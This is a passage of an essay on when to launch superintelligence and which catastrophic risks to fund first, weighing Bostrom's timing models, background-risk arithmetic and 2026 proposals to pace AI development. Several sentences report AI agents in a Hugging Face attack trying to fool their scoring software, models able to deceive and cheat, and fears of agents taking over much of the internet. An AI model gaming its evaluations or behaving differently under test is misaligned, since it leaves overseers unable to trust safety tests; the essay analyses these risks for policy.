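In one of his scenarios, the capability arrives in five years, and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. After that, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for three to four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for the next five years and 2% from then on. The best pauses in the table are his figures, and the risks follow from his assumptions.

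| Risk today | Risk when the capability arrives | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 6 weeks | 2.5% |
| 20% | 12% | 3.6 months | 8% |
| 50% | 30% | 1.3 years | 15% |
| 80% | 47% | 3 years | 21% |

If people could also choose when the capability arrives, the best choice in the model would often be to get it sooner. Someone who starts from a 20% risk should skip the five-year wait, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10%. This is slightly more dangerous than launching at 8%, but the benefits arrive four years sooner. Bostrom's motto for this policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

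The policy depends on the burst of safety progress at the end, and Bostrom chose the 70% figure only to illustrate the idea. If safety progress were no faster after the capability arrived than before, there would be no special reason to rush towards that capability. Someone must also be able to pause. The simplest way is for the leading developer to use up its lead over its rivals, but Bostrom thinks the present lead, whoever has it, is a few months. That might be enough for the second row of the table, but not for the third or fourth.

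Tests would help people decide when to end the pause. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the machine is, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. The best plan is then to let the test results determine when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%.

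Such tests can reveal a very dangerous machine but can't distinguish well between moderately dangerous ones. If a machine is equally likely to have a 5% or a 95% risk, passing one test raises the probability of the lower figure to 95%. If the two possible risks are 10% and 20%, a pass raises it to only 53%. The model also assumes that a machine behaves the same way in a test as it would outside. Developers can't take this for granted, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool their scoring software.

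Medical advances that did not need superintelligence would also change the calculation. If treatments brought death rates down to the level of a healthy 20-year-old when the capability arrived, the best pause with a starting risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 years to about six. Slowing ageing by other means would therefore save lives directly and strengthen the case for waiting for a safer machine.

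### Background risk and transition risk

In Bostrom's calculations, the main drawback of waiting is that people die of ordinary causes. Someone who cares mostly about humanity's survival would focus instead on the chance that another disaster destroys civilisation before superintelligence is launched. This is a background risk, which accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, as the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war does. Launching a superintelligence carries a transition risk, a danger people face once, when they move from one situation to another.

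Bostrom cites a simple model by Damon Binder, published in 2021, that weighs the two against each other. Let h be the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, and let p be the chance that superintelligence does so if people launch it at time t. The model assumes that a successful launch ends all the other dangers. Humanity has to survive until the launch, and the launch has to succeed:

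chance of success = e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

As people wait, the first part shrinks by a proportion h each year, while the second part grows as the machine gets safer. The product stops rising when the second part grows at exactly the rate at which the first part shrinks. The rule is therefore to wait as long as the chance of a successful launch is growing by a larger proportion per year than h, and then to launch. If p falls at a rate r, then 1 − p grows by r × p a year, and the best moment comes when:

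r × p = h × (1 − p), or p = h/(h + r)

The table starts from a 20% risk that falls at a rate of 10% a year.

| Background risk per year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 53 years | 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
| 2.5% | None | 20% | 80% |

Apart from the small correction m1, this is the same rule as in Bostrom's basic model, with humanity's yearly chance of destruction in place of one person's yearly chance of death. An average person with 40 years to live has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, the rate in the last row. Humanity's yearly chance of destruction is probably far lower. Much of the disagreement about timing between the person-affecting and impersonal views comes from this difference.

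Greater danger from ordinary human error therefore favours launching sooner. Someone who thinks an accidental war could wipe out humanity at any moment has a reason to accept more risk from AI. But most of the accidents people fear would leave survivors who could rebuild and launch superintelligence later, so only disasters that permanently ruin humanity's prospects belong in h. The best wait lengthens from 30 years to 53 if h is the superforecasters' yearly rate for extinction without AI (about 0.01%) instead of their rate for global catastrophe (about 0.1%).

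People can also reduce the background risk. If they cut it from 1% a year to 0.1%, the chance of success rises from 84% to 96%, and they can wait 30 years instead of eight. With a background risk of 1% a year, no launch date offers a better chance than 84%. A high background risk is a reason to hurry only after people have done what they can to lower it.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, made a similar comparison using the 2008 Oxford survey. Its model calculates the increase in AI risk that would cancel the benefit of AI arriving sooner, which is fewer years exposed to other risks. If the survey's 14 percentage points of extinction risk from causes other than AI were spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, AI arriving a year earlier would avoid less than 0.2 points of risk. The earlier arrival would then increase total extinction risk if it raised the risk from AI from 5% to more than about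 5.2%.

Binder's model implies that when several groups can launch, an improvement in safety could make a catastrophe more likely, unless people could also stop governments from launching early. A government that fears defeat in a war may act on its own chance of destruction instead of humanity's. If it puts that chance at 5% a year, under the formula it should launch once the risk from launching falls to 33%, while humanity as a whole might do better to wait until the risk reached 1%. Suppose researchers then find a technique that cuts the risk from 40% to 30%. A government that would have waited at 40% would now launch.

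### If future generations count

Bostrom himself took the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Delaying advanced technology loses the lives it would have made possible, and across the whole of space this loss is enormous. But extinction loses everything that would have followed, so even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. If civilisation could last 100 million years at a steady level, a delay of 1,000 years would lose 0.001% of the future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to a million years.

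This comparison leaves out background risk. If that risk is 0.1% a year, humanity would probably not survive a 1,000-year delay, so waiting that long makes sense only in a much safer world.

The same problem affects very strict safety standards. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues have suggested a threshold of 0.001% a century for existential risk. If that were the limit for the launch itself, a 20% risk that fell at a rate of 10% a year would take 99 years to reach it. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the last 69 of those years would reduce the risk from AI by one percentage point and add almost seven points of risk from other causes. In Binder's model, such a strict limit is best only if the background risk is about one in a million a year. The limit looks more reasonable if safety research is fast, because a risk that halved every year would fall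 below it within 15 years.

In 2024, the economist Charles Jones modelled a related choice, in which AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as people use it. A planner who wants the greatest total well-being has to decide how long to keep using it. According to Bostrom's summary, the results are highly sensitive to how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. A simpler case shows why. If doubling everyone's income would make life 10% better, the doubling is worth at most a 9% risk of losing everything. If people are already so rich that doubling their income would make life only 1% better, it is worth less than a 1% risk.

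Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates. Longer lives are therefore a much better reason to take the risk than greater wealth. Faster growth alone would be a weak reason to accept even a small chance of extinction, at least in countries that are already rich.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade others that future generations matter. Bostrom says openly that he has set future generations aside. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Readers may remember the surgery comparison and forget that it depends on a moral view Bostrom does not necessarily hold.

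Several people made the same complaint in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom replied that he was not arguing that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorsing it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. This is a fair defence of writing the paper, and the paper says that it does not support any particular policy. But the conclusions change a lot if people care even slightly about those who come later.

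One reader tested this by assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the basic model, with a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, a purely self-interested population waits 9.4 years and launches at a 19% risk. A population willing to make the 10% sacrifice can wait almost 20 years, by which time the risk is about 6%.

A critic in the discussion argued that if earlier generations had reasoned as Bostrom does, they might have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. The objection goes a little too far, because under Bostrom's simple model the gamble isn't worth taking when the chance of success is below about 3%. But under the same model, any generation with a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years should still have accepted a 96% chance of ending the human race. Most people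 would find that monstrous, probably because they care about more than their own lifespans.

Bostrom answered that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and not much to living people in other countries. The critic agreed that people value future generations less than themselves, but pointed out that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic's argument is stronger, because Bostrom's model depends on people being indifferent to extinction, and the behaviour of governments supports only the weaker claim that people value future generations less.

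Häggström's other main objection is about consent. He suspects that if ordinary people were asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would find the question absurd. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence, but he does not require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. In reply to a similar point online, he said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and that his analysis does not depend on who ought to decide. That answers the charge that the calculation is useless, but it does not give a company the right to impose the risk on 8 billion people without their consent, though they never agreed to the present death rate either.

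In the model, death is also the worst possible outcome. One reader imagined a superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people and kept everyone else in permanent servitude. If there is a 10% chance of a future as bad as a successful one is good, the highest acceptable risk of death falls from 97% to 77%. If the chance is 49%, no risk of death would be acceptable.

Other critics noted that Bostrom gives no probability that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence. He models what would happen if it did, and he agrees that progress in longevity research would be a good reason to wait longer. The likelihood of such progress over the next 30 years may affect the best date more than many of the details in his tables do.

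### Is it safer to stand still?

In Binder's model, a permanent ban on superintelligence is always a mistake. A constant background risk, however small, eventually destroys humanity, so any chance of a successful launch is better than none. This assumes that only superintelligence can bring the background risk down towards zero. If better treaties, vaccines and warning systems could do so, humanity would not need to risk building superintelligence.

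Bostrom also cites a more general argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner from 2020. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten this period and so improve the chance of survival, even if it made each year more dangerous. If the period lasted 200 years with a 0.5% risk of extinction each year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving it. If faster growth halved the period but raised the yearly risk to 0.8%, the chance would be 45%.

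The result depends on where the danger comes from. A false alarm can start a nuclear war in any year in which missiles are ready to launch, so a shorter period means fewer chances for disaster. But if each dangerous invention carries its own risk, faster progress brings the same inventions in fewer years and leaves the total risk unchanged. In the example, the yearly risk would double to 1%, and the chance of survival would still be 37%. It might be lower, because people would have less time to learn from each mistake. The case for speed is therefore strong when the danger comes from background risks such as accidental nuclear war, but weak when it comes from new inventions, the black balls in Bostrom's urn.

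A badly designed pause could also be more dangerous than none. Bostrom warns that if developers stopped building AI while others kept improving chips and algorithms, AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. Work might move to secret projects or to less careful countries. An exception for national security could shift it from civilian laboratories to the military, and a worldwide enforcement agency could become tyrannical. A pause that came too early might achieve little and make people less willing to accept another when it mattered.

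These are all real possibilities, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are. A short pause that inspectors could verify, with a fixed end date and no military exception, would avoid several of them. His models also show that a pause is worth most when a very capable system already exists and researchers can study it, but that is also when its owners would have the most to gain by launching it.

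## Which dangers should be reduced first?

Governments and donors have to choose which dangers to reduce first, because money and skilled people used to make AI safer are not available for work on missiles, germs or emergency food. The largest danger isn't always the best choice, since extra effort may hardly reduce it. If cutting a 5% risk by a tenth costs the same as cutting a 1% risk by four-fifths, the smaller risk should come first, because that cut removes 0.8 percentage points of risk instead of 0.5.

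They seldom cost the same. If the cut to the larger risk costs $1 billion and the cut to the smaller one costs $4 billion, each billion removes 0.5 points from the larger risk but only 0.2 from the smaller. Researchers who advise donors usually split this calculation into three parts:

risk removed per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the size of the risk. Tractability is the share of that risk that 1% more work would remove. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases that work. An extra $1 million doubles annual spending in a field that spends $1 million a year but raises it by only 0.1% in one that spends $1 billion.

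Which danger to reduce first depends on how much has already been spent on each. If every doubling of work on AI removes 0.5 points of risk, and every doubling of work on engineered germs removes 0.3, the best split of a fixed budget is 5 to 3 in favor of AI. Giving everything to AI would be a mistake, because the first dollars spent on germs remove more risk than the last dollars spent on AI.

The ranking also depends on whether people count mass death or only extinction. Suppose the same money would cut any danger in the 2022 forecasting tournament by a tenth. On the superforecasters' figures for global catastrophe, spending it on nuclear weapons would cut the risk by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for AI. On the experts' figures, spending it on AI would cut the risk by 1.2 points, compared with 0.8 for nuclear weapons. For extinction, AI comes first on both groups' figures. The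 experts thought AI about eight times as likely to cause extinction as the superforecasters did, but each group rated it a little over five times as likely to do so as nuclear weapons. Nuclear work would therefore do more to prevent extinction only if the money cut nuclear risk by a share more than five times as large as the share it would cut from AI risk.

### AI first

Yudkowsky, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), both singled out AI because building it safely would help with all the other dangers. A superintelligence that shared human aims could design vaccines and help to enforce treaties, but even excellent vaccines would not protect the world from a hostile superintelligence. Both men therefore wanted a safe superintelligence to arrive before other very powerful inventions, such as machines that build things atom by atom.

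The argument that a good superintelligence would also remove other dangers adds more to the case for working on AI first if those dangers are severe. Suppose a research project moves half a percentage point of probability from a bad Singularity to a good one, and that humanity would afterwards face a 10% chance of ruin from other dangers. The project would add 0.45 points to humanity's chance of lasting survival if the AI left those dangers in place and 0.5 points if it removed them, a difference that is hardly a reason to change priorities. With an 80% chance of later ruin, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.5. The argument is therefore strongest for people who are very pessimistic about war and biotechnology. It is weaker if superintelligence is 70 years away, because a superintelligence built then would come too late to prevent a war in 2040.

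For a long time the main objection to putting AI safety first was that nobody knew what useful work on it would look like. In a discussion of Wei Dai's post *Against "AI risk"* (2012), one commenter predicted that Bill Gates would work on the problem once it became clear what to do about it. That objection is much weaker now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares safety work on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, because they are capable enough to deceive people and cheat. Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training exercises, for example, would have been impossible in 2012.

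Dai, a cryptographer, complained instead that people who worried about the Singularity talked too much about a single accident, in which a machine rapidly improves itself and destroys humanity. His own list of dangers included a highly destructive war, harmful ideas that spread and replace human values, copied human minds that multiply until they are all poor, and a ruling mind that settles permanently on a bad form of civilisation. He found it strange to assume, before any analysis, that all the risks and opportunities must involve AI.

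Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, replied that copied minds are a kind of AI, so most of Dai's list was already AI risk. He considered the remaining dangers smaller or less neglected. His definition is reasonable, but a narrow reading of "AI risk" can still mislead people. Dai feared that AI researchers would consider their work harmless as long as it was unlikely to destroy the Earth at once. He thought the real problem was how to build or become a superintelligence that shares human values, and that any progress was bad if it brought the deadline closer without helping to solve that problem. For example, a company that prevented every break-in of the kind seen in 2026 might still hand a superintelligence to a dictator.

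### Weapons and germs first

Sotos and others would start with the means of destruction that people already control. Starting there requires no forecast about superintelligence, and some of the remedies are well understood. In Barrett and colleagues' model of accidental nuclear war, for instance, keeping missile submarines away from the other side's coasts cut the median risk by two-thirds, and no AI safety measure has a comparable estimate.

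Work to reduce the dangers from weapons and germs also reduces the danger from AI, which weakens the claim that only AI safety work helps with all the other dangers. It lets people wait longer for a safer AI, and it would leave a hostile AI with fewer ways to kill them.

Shulman argued against putting germs first. He thought engineered germs were much more likely to cause a catastrophe than extinction, whereas for AI the two chances were close. Most people are about as willing to act against a catastrophe as against extinction, so he expected work on germs to attract plenty of money anyway. Small outbreaks also prompt governments to prepare for larger ones. According to Shulman, Gates thought AI the greater extinction risk but preferred to work on disease because he considered it easier to reduce and more likely to cause a catastrophe in the medium term.

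Some of this is out of date. AI is no longer obscure, and the attack on Hugging Face was an early, survivable warning of the kind Shulman expected from germs. A large health budget also doesn't guarantee much work on the worst cases. In *The Precipice*, Ord pointed out that the office supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had only four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's.

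### Resilience first

Food reserves, spare parts and shelters can help in a disaster of any cause. Suppose there are four dangers, each with a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe. A programme that cuts one of these chances by 30% removes 0.6 percentage points of risk. A general programme that cuts each by only 10% removes 0.8 points, and might also help against a danger nobody has thought of. The superforecasters apparently took such dangers seriously, since their estimates for AI, nuclear weapons and disease added up to less than half of their estimate for extinction from all causes.

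The philosopher Karim Jebari developed this argument in a 2015 paper on extinction risks that nobody can foresee. Engineers often add safety barriers without knowing exactly what will go wrong, and he proposed doing the same for humanity with self-sufficient underground refuges where some people would always live. Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford, examined refuges the same year and was less convinced of their value. Submarine crews, isolated peoples and government bunkers already provide some of the same protection, and he found few disasters in which purpose-built refuges would make the difference between recovery and extinction.

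The case for stored food is stronger than the case for refuges, because food could save billions of people who would not fit in a refuge. But resilience would do much less against an opponent that adapts. If one of the four dangers is a hostile AI and the general programme has no effect on it, the programme removes 0.6 points instead of 0.8 and is no better than the specialised programme.

### Present harms first

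In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm through biased decisions, surveillance and false information. They feared that talk of extinction would distract governments. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain that tested whether such talk distracts the public. Reading about existential risk did not make participants less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but legislators have limited time and might behave differently.

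Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, make a deeper criticism. They call the study of global catastrophes "vital" but object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines a hope for superior posthuman beings, the view that people should maximise total well-being, and the belief that the far future matters most. They point out that under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would, but few people would agree. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes the view that people should maximise total well-being.

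Cremer and Kemp also worry that a small and unrepresentative group might justify dangerous measures by appealing to enormous numbers of imaginary future people. They want researchers to separate the study of how disasters happen from the question of which future would be best, and they want the public to have more say over policy. Their argument removes a common reason for putting the prevention of extinction above everything else, though it doesn't show that present harms are worse than extinction.

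The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the same reasoning with mathematics in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose that each century of human life has value v, and that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. Surviving this century is then worth v/r in total, counting all the later centuries that people can expect. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r, so the gain is:

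f × r × v/r = f × v

Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century of human life, however large the risk was, because the same danger returns in the next century. Being more pessimistic about the future therefore doesn't make prevention more valuable.

The result changes greatly if the danger is temporary. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, surviving this century would be worth 1,000 centuries, and removing a 20% risk now would be worth 200. Thorstad doubts that there are good grounds to expect such a fall. A safe superintelligence might lower the risk that far, but then the case for reducing extinction risk first would depend on a hopeful view of the Singularity.

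One can also argue for preventing extinction by counting only people alive today. At about $5,000 per life, a typical estimate for the best malaria charities, $1 billion saves some 200,000 people. Spending the same sum on preventing extinction saves as many on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points. That reduction may be easy to achieve, but nobody could tell whether a project had achieved it. Malaria charities can measure much more of what they achieve, which is a good reason to keep funding them.

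### Where the money has gone

Cremer and Kemp added up the grants from Open Philanthropy, one of the largest private funders in this area. By December 2021, it had given $196 million for work on AI risks (not all of them existential), $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for global catastrophic risks in general.

The tournament took place the following year, so we can use its forecasts to compare the grants with the dangers. On the experts' figures for global catastrophe, the foundation had spent about $16 million for each percentage point of risk from AI and $33 million for each point from engineered germs. On the superforecasters' figures, it had spent $92 million per point on AI and $124 million per point on engineered germs. By either measure, it had given AI less than its share. Governments add to the imbalance by spending billions on public health,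 some of which also protects people against engineered germs.

The field of AI safety has grown since then. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on it full time, and the British government gives its AI Security Institute around £66 million a year. AI developers also employ safety staff but do not publish comparable budgets, so nobody can calculate a reliable total.

Total spending can overstate how much goes to reducing a danger, as it does with nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimated that nine states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. Some of this pays for better warning systems and locks, but most pays for weapons and the means to deliver them. Private funders have spent perhaps only $30 million a year on reducing the danger since the MacArthur Foundation, long the largest of them, withdrew. Another million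 dollars would add noticeably to that work, though private experts can only advise the governments that control the missiles.

### Speeding up defences and slowing down dangers

People can try to change the order in which inventions arrive instead of choosing one danger to reduce first. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that a defence would be ready before anyone needed it. He called this differential technological development. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues divided protective technologies into those that make a risky invention safer, those that defend against it and those that replace it.

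Screening DNA orders is a current example. Many companies make DNA to order, and software can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences before it ships. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that this software often failed to recognise them. They warned the software's makers before publishing, and the improved programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* (2026) that the United States had a national policy on screening by late November 2026.

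Critics doubt that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance. For example, safety researchers helped develop a method of training AI on human ratings of its answers. The method made models better behaved, but it also made them much more useful as products, which drew more money into the race to build them. In 1980, David Collingridge described the general problem that people don't know enough about a new technology's effects to control it, and by the time they do, too many people depend on it.

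Another objection is that society has little choice over which technologies it gets. Matthew Barnett and two co-founders of the AI company Mechanize argued this in 2025, on the grounds that inventions appear once the necessary parts exist, often in several places at once. Simultaneous discovery is common and makes permanent bans difficult, but a temporary delay can still help. If a vaccine takes two years to make, holding back a germ for two years could prevent a disaster.

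Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter explains why developing protective technology is easier than slowing dangerous technology. One company can improve its screening software without anyone else's permission, but slowing a dangerous technology usually requires most of the people working on it to agree, and sometimes all of them.

### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, as reported in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and two of Anthropic's other founders signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), stressed that they were asking for the means to slow down later,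 not for a slowdown now.

A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked for much more than this. It called for a moratorium on superintelligence and had gathered over 50,000 signatures by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it.

The companies wanted the government's help because they faced a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described. In such a dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and makes the world only slightly safer. The government had already shown that it could delay models. According to Fortune (2026), export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials' concerns had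 led OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in restricted stages.

Amodei's essay, published in September, went further than the employees had. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack showed how a group of agents might behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

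- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and work out how to verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step. The second needs government support, partly because the law restricts agreements between competitors.

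President Trump rejected an AI slowdown within days of CEOs calling for one, telling journalists that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he sees AI mainly as a contest with China and that Congress was too divided to act. Even China's leader, Xi Jinping, took a different position from Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026).

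The administration later agreed on some controls with the industry. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in late September, and officials met them on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. These measures may reveal problems sooner, but they do not limit speed.

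British Prime Minister Andy Burnham is seeking a broader agreement. He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to adopt common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico, describes the difficulty of winning over both the United States and China. Few people yet know what the agreement would contain.

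Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law based on five principles. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains them. Developers would have to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell. Independent testers could block a dangerous model, and outside evaluators would work inside each company. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Regulators could stop the training or release of models above certain levels of ability if the safeguards were not good enough.

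Anthropic has adopted a weaker version for itself. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports a 14-day waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. The company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI had also suggested measuring the pace of AI by how well new models predict text.

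How much a delay helps depends on how fast safety improves. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, a six-week delay reduces a 20% risk by about a quarter of a percentage point, and a two-year delay reduces it to about 16%. If research halves the risk every year, a two-year delay reduces it to 5%. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He gives no figures, but he must expect something closer to the faster rate, and he may be right.

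The voluntary delays are also small compared with the acceleration. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. At that speed, progress that used to take a year takes 26 weeks, so a six-week delay restores less than a quarter of the 26 weeks lost.

Mowshowitz supports most of the proposed law but doubts that it would be strict enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he warns that companies could meet the formal requirements of a risk assessment without being honest, and says that evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, partly because developers want to protect their trade secrets. He also complains that Amodei gives no reasons for his claim that AI can be built safely. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible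 and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that included every country. The question is useful because a verified worldwide pause would remove the danger of losing the race but would still delay cures.

### Measures that make sense on most estimates

A long ban on AI is a good policy only if the danger from AI is large and the other dangers are small. Rushing to build AI is a good policy only if nearly the opposite is true. Some less drastic measures are worth taking whether the chance of ruin this century is 1%, as superforecasters estimated, or 25%, as AI safety leaders estimated in a poll.

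| Measure | If the risk from AI is small | If the risk from AI is large | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen DNA orders | Makes it harder for people to obtain dangerous germs | Makes it harder for a hostile AI too | Some suppliers may not take part |
| Keep nuclear launch decisions with people and give them more time | Fewer false alarms could lead to war | A machine's single wrong inference could not start one | Rivals have to trust or verify each other |
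| Plan emergency food supplies | Fewer people starve after a war or a huge volcanic eruption | Helps if AI disrupts trade, but much less against an AI that hunts survivors | Plans may fail if nobody practises them |
| Let outsiders inspect AI developers and report incidents quickly | Finds ordinary security failures | Gives people more time to stop a dangerous system | Companies may limit access |

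Several of these measures also reduce harm today. Screening and better disease monitoring protect people from ordinary crimes and outbreaks, and inspectors who look for dangerous behaviour in AI may also find biased or insecure products. Someone who puts present harms first can therefore support these measures without accepting any estimate of extinction risk.

Policies that keep later choices open are also useful when people disagree so much about the risk. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) lists transparency laws for developers, export controls on advanced chips, and collecting data on how AI affects jobs. Transparency and better data would help people judge whether to speed up or slow down. Export controls are more doubtful, because they might either preserve time for caution or persuade China that it has to race. Amodei considers such policies insufficient, since AI can change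 greatly in the years a legislature may need to pass a law. This is a good reason to agree in advance on which test results or incidents would trigger a slowdown, and on who would have the authority to order it.
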